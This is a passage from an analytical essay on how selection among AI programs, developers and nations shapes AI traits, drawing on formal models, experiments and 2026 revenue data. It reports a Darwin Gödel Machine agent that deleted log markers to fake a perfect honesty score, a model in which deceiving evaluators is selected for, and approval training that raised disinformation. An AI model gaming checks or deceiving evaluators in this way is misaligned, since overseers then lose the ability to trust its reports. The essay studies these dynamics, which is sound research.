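Fitness does not necessarily rise on such a tree. If each program has only one possible successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, humans have no alternatives to choose from, and fitness can fall towards zero however carefully they allocate computing power. In the Price equation, the whole decline appears in the transmission term.

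#### The lineage exponent

Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do, and on what their own successors are like. Let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation, taken as a geometric mean.

For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After two generations, A has 3 descendants and B has 2. After three generations the numbers are 3 and 4, and after ten they are 3 and 512. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

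Harris proves that, if all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. But nobody can observe an exponent in advance. A developer that compared A and B by their current scores would choose A and might delete B before its advantage appeared. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many generations, and commercial language models have had only a handful.

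#### What η-locking adds

Harris identifies a condition, η-locking, under which fitness rises to the highest reachable value, provided that value is finite. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only produces further copies of itself.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and at least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring become locked copies (η = 0.1). A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows 1.9-fold each generation, while the unlocked programs as a group grow at most 1.8-fold (0.9 × 2). The locked line therefore outgrows them and all locked lines with lower fitness. Only a locked line with higher fitness can overtake it. The same argument holds for fitness values closer and closer to 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

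A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This keeps the long-run average growth factor above η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking cannot prevent large numbers of useless programs from appearing repeatedly.

A developer could imitate locking by keeping old models' weights and continuing to run them. However, Harris's locked copies keep their fitness forever, while a real model loses users as better rivals appear. If locking works, it also leaves almost no computing power for programs that still produce new designs, because locked copies come to make up almost the entire population.

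#### Why deception can spread

Harris then splits fitness into a part that a program earns through genuine capability and a part that it earns by deceiving its evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that the two parts vary independently and are inherited independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2, only a program with both at their maximum reaches the highest fitness of 12. A fully capable but honest program has a fitness of 10, so a maximally fit deceptive line that starts at the same size as an honest one is about six times as large after ten generations (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

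The result depends on deception being rewarded. If evaluators catch enough deception and cut the computing power of the programs responsible, f_D is negative and selection works against deception. Harris shows that even a small reward for deception is enough to produce the result, given unlimited time and no trade-off with capability, but he does not estimate how often deception succeeds.

### Would objective criteria help?

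Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgment. This could remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the task, a problem AI researchers call reward hacking.

His own theorem shows how serious that problem is, because the proof works for any independent trait that adds to fitness. f_D could equally represent exploiting a bug in an automated test. If humans replace their judgment with such a test, selection maximises test exploitation instead of deception. That may still be an improvement if the exploits are easier to find than deception, or less harmful outside the test.

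*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case that suggests exploiting a test and hiding a fault can be the same act. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents modify their own code and keep the versions that score well. Researchers working on the system wanted to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, and they detected these claims through markers in the agents' logs. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. No human judged the result, but the score would have misled anyone who relied on it.

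Many important traits also have no well-defined test. A program can prove a theorem or pass software tests, but there is no similar check of whether it gives honest advice to a worried user. If reproduction depends only on what is easy to check, honesty can decline without affecting fitness. Harris's results allow for this, because under certain conditions the expected benefit to people approaches the level associated with the highest fitness, which may be low. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the expected benefit can be disastrous even when nearly all programs have the highest fitness.

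Because objective tests measure only part of fitness well, a developer would still need people to investigate the rest. Their findings would need enough weight in the decision to stop a high-scoring program from becoming a parent.

### How search speeds up adaptation

Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts through selection, inherited learning and deliberate search. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only those who choose the action that suits the current environment reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability p, and members of a lineage choose it with probability f. If successful individuals have m offspring each, the lineage's expected log growth is

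I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when f = p. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out as soon as the second one succeeded, so it does best to divide its members between the two. The growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently is its growth regret:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

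In the main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves optimally, while the rest still choose the first action with probability 0.4. Their regret, Δ, is 0.081, so they grow about 8% more slowly per generation than the adapted lineage.

| Type of adaptation | What happens to the poorly adapted lineage | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until 1% of regret remains |
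|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays fixed, and the adapted lineage replaces it | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, closes a fraction λ = 0.1 of the gap each generation and passes this on | −2 log(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries a variant that closes up to half the gap, then learns as before | 0.21 + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

G is the expected gain from search, here 0.31. The Darwinian and Lamarckian long-run rates are fairly similar, but the Darwinian population takes much longer to reach its rate because the adapted lineage is so rare at first. Learning avoids this delay because the other individuals can improve without being replaced.

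Lamarckian adaptation has the higher long-run rate only if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), a threshold of 0.078 in this example. Agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian adaptation because it adds search to learning. Trying ten variants per generation instead of one reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. The improvement is limited because no variant can close more than half the gap.

These speeds rely on the generous assumption that every variant moves in the right direction and an evaluator always identifies the best one. In Harris's model, a program can produce a successor that is worse than itself. Lo and Zhao's numbers show how much search could help if it worked well, and are not forecasts for real AI systems.

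### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, p̃. Search and learning then move the lineage towards p̃, while reproduction still depends on the true environment. Regret measured against p̃ falls exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator. But true regret stops falling at R(p̃), which is above zero, and trying more variants only makes the lineage reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

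The population can recover because the adapted lineage kept the right behaviour and grows faster, but recovery is slow when the error is small. Suppose the right value is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. The regret at 0.55 is about 0.005, so selection reduces the population's regret at a long-run rate of only 0.01 per generation, and reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 450 generations. The corresponding rate for the search that caused the error is 0.82.

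For AI, recovery would require a surviving lineage that nobody had optimised for the faulty evaluation. If every developer trained on the same benchmark, there might be no such lineage. The error would also have to reduce real success. A fault that harms the public but not the developer causes no growth regret, so selection would never correct it.

### An experiment with self-replicating models

Hintze tested selection on language models that reproduce. Each "organism" is a very small language model, and its genome is the text of a Python program that trains the next model to write out the same program. Separate software runs the program, trains the offspring and samples text from it. Errors in the sampled text are the mutations. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral genomes under Hintze's direction.

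The main experiment had a population of 100. In every generation, each organism received 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used part of them for its own training and one trillion for each offspring. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The software then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, including those that didn't work.

The ancestor was designed to copy itself poorly, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average was 92%. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break in the part of the genome that sets the training options, which fused two instructions and disabled both.

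| Organism | Effect of the mutation | Training cost (trillion operations) | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| After the first mutation | Slightly wider network, more training steps allowed | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| After the second mutation | Learning rate 2.5 times as high | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

All 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations. The first mutation made training use more resources and so reduced the number of offspring, but it spread because many more of them worked. This was a single population, and most organisms in its early generations failed, so it shows that selection can improve such models but not how reliably.

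In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used in training. A mutant that had destroyed its training options barely trained, and it was chosen as the parent in 99 of 100 draws in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. The mutant had by far the highest immediate fitness, but its lineage didn't last, and Harris's lineage exponent captures this difference. The selection rule also rewarded the wrong thing, as in Lo and Zhao's theorem.

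Hintze also tried organisms that copied their weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating. In each of these, a mutation had turned the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, which Python ignores. Perfect copying spread because it produced no broken offspring, but it ended the population's evolution. Harris's locked copies also end evolution when they take over.

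### How much of AI development AI already does

In Harris's model, programs design their successors and humans only allocate computing power. Real development is still some way from that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers a June 2026 report by Anthropic on how much of the company's programming its model Claude had taken over, and The Decoder's headline puts the share of code above 90%. Both figures come from Anthropic and measure how much code Claude writes, not how much of the design it decides. An engineer who chooses the experiment, lets Claude write the program and then reviews it has still made the most important choices.

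The Next Web reports that human review has become the main bottleneck at Anthropic. Review is the step at which people can still reject a change, so if reviewers check less to keep up, more of Claude's variations reach the next model without anyone having selected them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself in a scenario where AI makes development more efficient but humans keep control of its direction.

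Hintze's experiments also show that today's strongest models can't yet reproduce the way his tiny ones do. Five of the nine flagship models he asked wrote a working self-replicating genome, but only for a very small network. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model that took substantial resources to copy by teaching.

### Number of lineages, turnover, inheritance and the tie to success

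Nobody has published a count of AI lineages. The leaderboard data that Singh and colleagues studied covered 42 developers, but many developers build on the same open models, so there may be fewer independent lineages. Hintze's population of 100 was probably larger than the number of separate lineages at the frontier.

A new major generation comes out about once a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although GPT-6.2 Astra followed only eleven weeks later. At eleven weeks per generation, Lo and Zhao's 145 Darwinian generations would take about 31 years, and their 6.2 agent-directed generations about 16 months. Selection among lineages is therefore too slow to correct most errors that search introduces, unless AI systems make generations much shorter.

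Inheritance across model generations is strongest through weights and weaker through a model's outputs, as it is among candidate models. Training recipes can outlast any set of weights and also pass between lineages.

How closely a trait is tied to a lineage's success depends on how developers choose which models to build on. In Hintze's main experiment, accurate copying led almost directly to more descendants. Among commercial models, a lineage's success is probably closely tied to performance on benchmarks and coding tasks. How closely it is tied to honesty is unknown, because no developer has published whether it builds on its more honest models more often.

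## Selection of developers in markets

Developers choose which models to build on, and customers and investors determine which developers can afford another generation of models. Economists have studied selection among firms since the 1950s and have measured it much better in other industries than anyone has in AI.

### Routines, profit and growth

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a market can favour efficient firms even if no manager knows what makes a firm efficient. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic, although no driver planned for it. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck. They don't need to maximise profit, so a market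 with little competition can keep many mediocre firms.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes, because routines persist while staff come and go. Routines are the firm's regular ways of hiring, setting prices and doing research. Profitable firms expand, which spreads their routines, and unprofitable firms shrink or search for new routines. An AI developer's routines include how it filters training data and who can block a release.

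A simple version of this theory gives each firm a market share sᵢ and a profit rate πᵢ:

s′ᵢ = sᵢ[1 + A(πᵢ − π̄)]

A measures how strongly growth responds to profit. If firms keep their traits, the market's average of any trait z changes by

Δz̄ = A Cov(π, z)

This is the Price equation's selection term, with each firm weighted by its market share. If unprofitable firms can grow as fast as profitable ones, A is near zero and selection on z is weak.

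This formula also leaves out some of the ways real markets change. A firm that closes has zero fitness, and a start-up may have no ancestor in the market. In an acquisition, one firm gains another's share without winning over its customers, and the buyer may keep the acquired firm's routines or drop them. Imitation changes a firm's routines without changing its share, so it belongs in the transmission term.

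### How much change comes from selection in other industries

Economists have divided the growth of an industry's productivity into similar parts. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method, from *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), gives each plant a share s and a productivity p, and calls the industry average P:

ΔP = Σ sᵢΔpᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ(pᵢ − P) + Σ ΔsᵢΔpᵢ + net entry

The first three sums cover plants that stay open. The "within" sum measures improvement with shares held fixed, the "between" sum measures shifts towards plants that were already productive, and the "cross" sum is positive if improving plants also grow. Net entry compares plants that open with plants that close.

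If no developers enter or exit the market, the between sum equals the Price equation's selection term divided by average fitness. The within and cross sums together equal the transmission term, also divided by average fitness. Adding the cross sum to the selection term instead gives Frank's second version of the equation, in which the transmission term measures redesign separately from success.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied the method to American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Productivity rose by about 10% counting all inputs and by about 26% counting only hours of labour. The table shows what percentage of each rise came from each source.

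| Productivity measure | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of all inputs | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Output per hour of labour | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |

Improvement within plants was the largest source on both measures, but its size differed between them. When a plant replaces workers with machines, its output per hour rises and its share of all hours worked falls, which makes the cross sum negative.

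In American retail during the 1990s, by contrast, the same economists found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to expanding national chains. A new shop can therefore be part of an existing firm's growth, so the result depends on whether one counts shops or firms.

Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). Improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than reallocation between them. Productivity explained at most about a fifth of the differences in firms' growth. If AI resembles manufacturing, most change in the traits of AI models happens inside developers, but nobody has measured the two contributions for AI.

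### Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of revenue

Revenue is a convenient measure of a developer's fitness because it helps pay for the next round of training. AI companies often quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, whereas quarterly revenue is what a company earned in three months. OpenAI's run rate combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

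| Period | Measure | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Run rate | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Summer 2026 | Run rate | 65 | 40 | 62% |
| Autumn 2026 | Run rate | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| July to September 2025 | Quarterly revenue | 1.4 | about 3.4 | 29% |
| April to June 2026 | Quarterly revenue | 11.6 | about 6.7 | 63% |
| July to September 2026 | Quarterly revenue | 17.0 | 10 | 63% |

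These figures differ in reliability. Anthropic gave the $9 billion run rate in a statement that appears in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. It reported the $81 billion to American regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) attributes OpenAI's figure of over $20 billion to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. The summer figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). No auditor has checked the run rates, and some rest on unnamed sources.

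Anthropic's quarterly figures are in its regulatory filings, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) summarise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's $10 billion to an unnamed source. The growth rates in the same article imply OpenAI's two earlier figures.

On both measures, Anthropic's share roughly doubled and then stopped rising. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%, so there was almost no selection between them by revenue.

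Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, but this figure was probably too high or measured something else. Compared with Anthropic's summer figure, it would put Anthropic's share at about half. Friar later said that OpenAI had ended September close to $50 billion, and The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that a separate Reuters source had also given $50 billion. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion corresponds to an average annual rate of only $40 billion.

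The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own part of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If OpenAI's method cut Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, for example, Anthropic's share would have risen from about 25% to 58% over the year instead of from 29% to 63%, which is about as large a rise.

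#### What the shift does to average traits

A shift in shares changes the revenue-weighted average of every trait on which the two developers differ. The average moves by the change in share multiplied by the difference in the trait. Suppose Anthropic's models refuse 6% of borderline requests and OpenAI's refuse 2%. When Anthropic's share rises from 31% to 62%, the average refusal rate rises from 3.2% to 4.5%, even if neither company changes its models and no customer cares about refusals.

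An average weighted by users could be quite different. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from businesses, so its models would probably count for less if each user had equal weight. The calculation also leaves out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer.

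Selection requires only that one developer grows faster than another, as with Lewontin's two strains of bacteria. Anthropic grew largely because of its programming tools, and not mainly by taking customers from OpenAI, whose own revenue nearly tripled in a year. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, and the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

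A dispute with the American government shows how a developer's safety stance can cost it sales. *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* (Small, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after its leaders sought limits on military use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. This cut off sales to the government and some other firms. Anthropic's run rate was about $19 billion at the time and more than four times as high by the end of October. Revenue may have grown because demand for programming tools far outweighed the lost sales, or because the stance attracted other customers, but total revenue can't show which.

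### Investors' capital as a cushion

In the simple theory, a firm that loses money shrinks. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, yet its revenue grew slightly faster than that of Anthropic, which had an operating loss of only $0.6 billion. A was therefore close to zero or slightly negative for that quarter, but one quarter of data from two firms is too little to estimate it reliably.

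OpenAI could grow despite its losses because investors expect future profits. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it could spend all of that, it could cover losses of $10.9 billion a quarter for about three years. A developer with this much capital can keep an unpopular product or a costly safety practice much longer than its sales alone would allow.

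Capital can also strengthen selection, because if investors give the most money to the fastest-growing developer, it can buy more computing power and pull further ahead. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, while OpenAI reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, largely because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. So a disappointing model can slow a developer's growth within weeks, even though the developer's capital protects it from failure.

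The protection may not last, because both companies have committed to heavy spending. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. If sales fall far short of the forecasts behind these contracts, the selection that investors had postponed could happen suddenly.

Profit is also hard to define for these companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, but without the adjustments it made an operating loss. Over the first nine months of 2026, it reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* attributes the loss largely to a rise in the value of certain convertible notes and related instruments. A study that used profit as fitness could rank Anthropic as a success or a failure,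 depending on which profit figure it used.

### Copying between developers

Alchian expected firms facing uncertainty to imitate whatever seemed to work for others. AI developers can copy an unusual amount from each other, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can train another model on them. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint adds that these customers probably include other AI laboratories training on its models' responses. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months, though an unknown share came from other violations. A developer earns more by selling to its imitators, but it may lose its lead as a result.

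Copying also weakens selection between developers. In the earlier example of caution, if OpenAI and Anthropic had copied each other until their refusal rates differed by 1 percentage point instead of 4, the same shift in market share would have raised the average refusal rate by 0.3 points instead of 1.2.

Competition can also lead a developer to change its own routines. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, before any rival with advertising could displace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort. By December, advertisements were bringing in $3 billion a year, about 6% of OpenAI's revenue run rate.

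### What happens when models train for customers' approval

Revenue figures show which developers grew, but not which behaviour customers reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social-media posts about news. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

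The training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different biographies. Each one comments on both messages and chooses the better.
3. The software keeps the message that the majority prefers and discards the other.
4. The model trains to produce messages like the preferred one.

In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

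The gains were modest. With text feedback, the trained Qwen won 50.5% of comparisons with its untrained version in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

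| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

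The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, or about 32 more false posts per 1,024. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more pitches per 1,024. The paper's abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

The results support a link between customers' approval and deception, but not a strict trade-off. Qwen barely improved at selling, yet it misrepresented products more often. Its extra false claims may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning, which Fraser and colleagues found can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to show whether the false claims came from training on what customers approved of or from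 fine-tuning itself.

The experiment also leaves out much of the competition between real firms. The simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't discover that the watch case isn't silicone, return it or avoid the seller next time, and there are no courts or regulators. Adding these would give honest developers some advantage, at least for lies that customers can detect. El and Zou's experiment is most relevant to a developer that trains on immediate approval, as OpenAI partly did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

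### Can prices contain AI that favours its own reproduction?

Economists usually expect firms to be discouraged from making bad products because buyers pay less for them. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) modeled whether this would work for machines that make more machines. Each machine consists of hardware and the software that controls it. A firm chooses how much electricity to give its machine, but the software controls how the output is divided. The machine first makes h copies of itself, then uses the remaining output for consumer goods. Each machine lasts one round, and the total supply of electricity is fixed.

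Suppose each machine produces three units of output with the usual amount of electricity, and h of those units are copies of itself. The efficient software has h = 1, so the machine replaces itself once and makes two consumer goods. A small programming error creates a machine with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 consumer goods. The outcome depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can see each machine's software perfectly, prices can keep the faulty machine from spreading. Under free competition, the price of two consumer goods exactly covers the efficient machine's electricity. If nobody will pay for copies of the faulty machine, its owner has only 1.9 consumer goods to sell, which doesn't cover the electricity bill, so the owner leaves the machine off and it doesn't reproduce. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices exist, but transparency alone doesn't guarantee them, because the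 faulty machine would still spread if both kinds sold for the same price.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, both kinds receive the same amount of electricity, and the number of faulty machines grows by 10% each round. As machines multiply, each gets less electricity, until it can produce only one copy of itself and nothing for people. This is the only stable outcome in the model.

Ely and Szentes prove that the same catastrophic outcome is the only stable one when buyers see an imperfect signal of what a machine produced, however accurate that signal is. This is because a machine with a small fault, h = 1 + ε, gains a reproductive advantage proportional to ε, but the market's penalty shrinks much faster than ε as ε approaches zero, since the machine's signals become hard to distinguish from normal ones.

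In a simplified version, the net growth advantage is ε − kε², where k measures the strength of the market's penalty. If k is 10, the fastest-spreading fault has an advantage of 2.5% per round and needs about 370 rounds to go from one machine in 10,000 to half of all machines. If k is 1,000, it needs about 37,000 rounds. Better monitoring can therefore greatly delay the result, though it doesn't change where the population ends up, and people could use that time to remove faulty machines.

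Ely and Szentes's model also differs from current AI development. Its machines load their own software onto every machine they build, and nobody can rewrite that software. Today's developers can copy an AI model from a stored original, check that the copy is exact and retrain a model that behaves badly. Ely and Szentes's model becomes more relevant as AI systems take over the design of their successors, since small changes in a new design are harder to detect than copying errors. On the other hand, it assumes that people control the electricity throughout, which is more favourable to humans than some scenarios.

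### Number of developers, turnover, inheritance and the tie to success

Singh and colleagues' leaderboard data covered 42 developers, but the revenue comparison covers only two, so a single popular programming tool or disappointing release can change the result.

Market shares can change quickly. Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue doubled in about seven months, which is shorter than the usual gap between major model generations. Developers themselves are replaced more slowly, because investors can keep a loss-making company going for years.

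Developers pass on routines through their staff, code, data and legal structure. Rivals can also inherit a developer's methods by copying them. Anthropic's legal structure is meant to make some of its aims hard to change. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a trust with no financial interest can generally elect most of the directors. Such rules can outlast many models, but they leave the directors to decide how much profit to give up.

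A developer's success is closely tied to its models' programming ability and usefulness to businesses, at least in 2026. Whether it is also tied to honesty or caution is unknown. El and Zou's experiment suggests that selecting for immediate approval can favour deception. The dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can lose sales over its safety stance and still grow.

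## Competition between national AI ecosystems

Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so a customer who switches from one to the other doesn't change how the United States fares against other countries. Selection among countries requires a whole national ecosystem, including its developers, chips and laws, to gain or lose ground. The best-developed theory of selection among groups this large is cultural group selection, from anthropology, in which norms and institutions spread because the groups that have them grow, survive or attract imitators.

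### How a group's culture spreads

Suppose one village has a rule for sharing irrigation water fairly and its neighbour has none. The rule can spread in three ways:

1. The neighbour collapses after a bad harvest, or the better-fed village conquers it.
2. Families move to the village with reliable water and follow its rule there.
3. The neighbour sees that the rule works and copies it.

Imitation is usually the fastest of the three processes, since it doesn't require a village to disappear or anyone to move. All three have rough counterparts in AI. A country's developers can fail or be sold to foreign buyers, engineers and investors can leave for a more successful country, and a government can copy another government's policy.

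Selection among groups also requires the groups to stay different. Migration quickly mixes genes, but cultural differences can last because newcomers often learn local customs and punishment can keep almost any custom stable, useful or not. Institutions are also hard to copy because outsiders rarely see all of their parts.

Punishment also affects the threshold described earlier for a trait that puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group. If villagers fine anyone who takes too much water, a farmer does better by following the rule than by breaking it. Selection within the village then no longer works against the rule, and competition between villages only has to favour one stable set of rules over another.

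### How much groups differ and how often they disappear

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups. On average, differences between neighbouring countries accounted for 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values, roughly ten times the genetic figure. If F in the earlier threshold is 0.08, a custom that disadvantages the individual spreads when its benefit to the group is more than 12.5 times the individual's loss. At a tenth of that F, the benefit would have to be more than 125 times the loss.

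The 8% figure shows that culture leaves more room for group selection than genes do, but it doesn't show that group selection took place. People in different countries would also answer differently if each person had simply adjusted to local conditions, even without learning anything from earlier generations.

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson searched records from New Guinea for groups that had disappeared. Turchin summarises their 1995 results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct per 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. At the median rate, half of all clans would disappear in about 95 years. A clan typically went extinct when it lost a war and most of its members joined relatives in other clans. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups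 in this way.

Turchin adds that although clans often went extinct, larger groups did not. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that language groups rarely replaced each other. He attributes this to mountains and forests that kept wars small and local. AI could show the same pattern, with fierce competition among developers within a country but little selection between countries.

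Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a different prediction of the theory. If competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose culture resembles their own. The researchers recorded the beliefs and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding peoples, and found this pattern. The result supports the theory, but groups that cooperate for other reasons may also grow more alike through contact.

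### Pinker's objections and Henrich's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that "group selection" is usually just another name for history. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, accepts that natural selection could act on groups if they split into daughter groups that inherited their traits, changed through blind errors, and competed to leave the most descendants. He argues that human societies fail on each point:

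- People judge a society's success by its wealth, power or territory instead of its number of copies.
- Leaders design new institutions on purpose, so the variation is not blind.
- The society that succeeds is usually the original one. The Roman Empire itself took over most of the ancient world, and not the last in a long line of slightly different daughter empires.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that group selection is a way of accounting for change, and that the choice of method depends on the problem, as an engineer chooses convenient coordinates to track a satellite. He also rejected the demand that copies be exact and errors blind. In Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book on cultural evolution, 19 of the 38 models had continuously varying traits that people copy with any amount of error. Some early models also included people who use their own insight to improve on what they copy.

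Henrich is right that the Price equation needs neither exact copying nor blind variation. But Pinker's point about descendants still matters for a theory meant to explain complex institutions, which take many rounds of inheritance to build. His point about success is also a practical warning, because a country can lead in revenue but trail in the number of models that others build on its work.

### Whether national ecosystems count as groups

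Developers in one country share its courts, electricity supply and government, so they can gain or suffer together. But much of what they depend on is abroad. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The European Union matters more to AI as a market and a lawmaker than as a home for leading developers.

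The three ecosystems do differ in ways that could be under selection.

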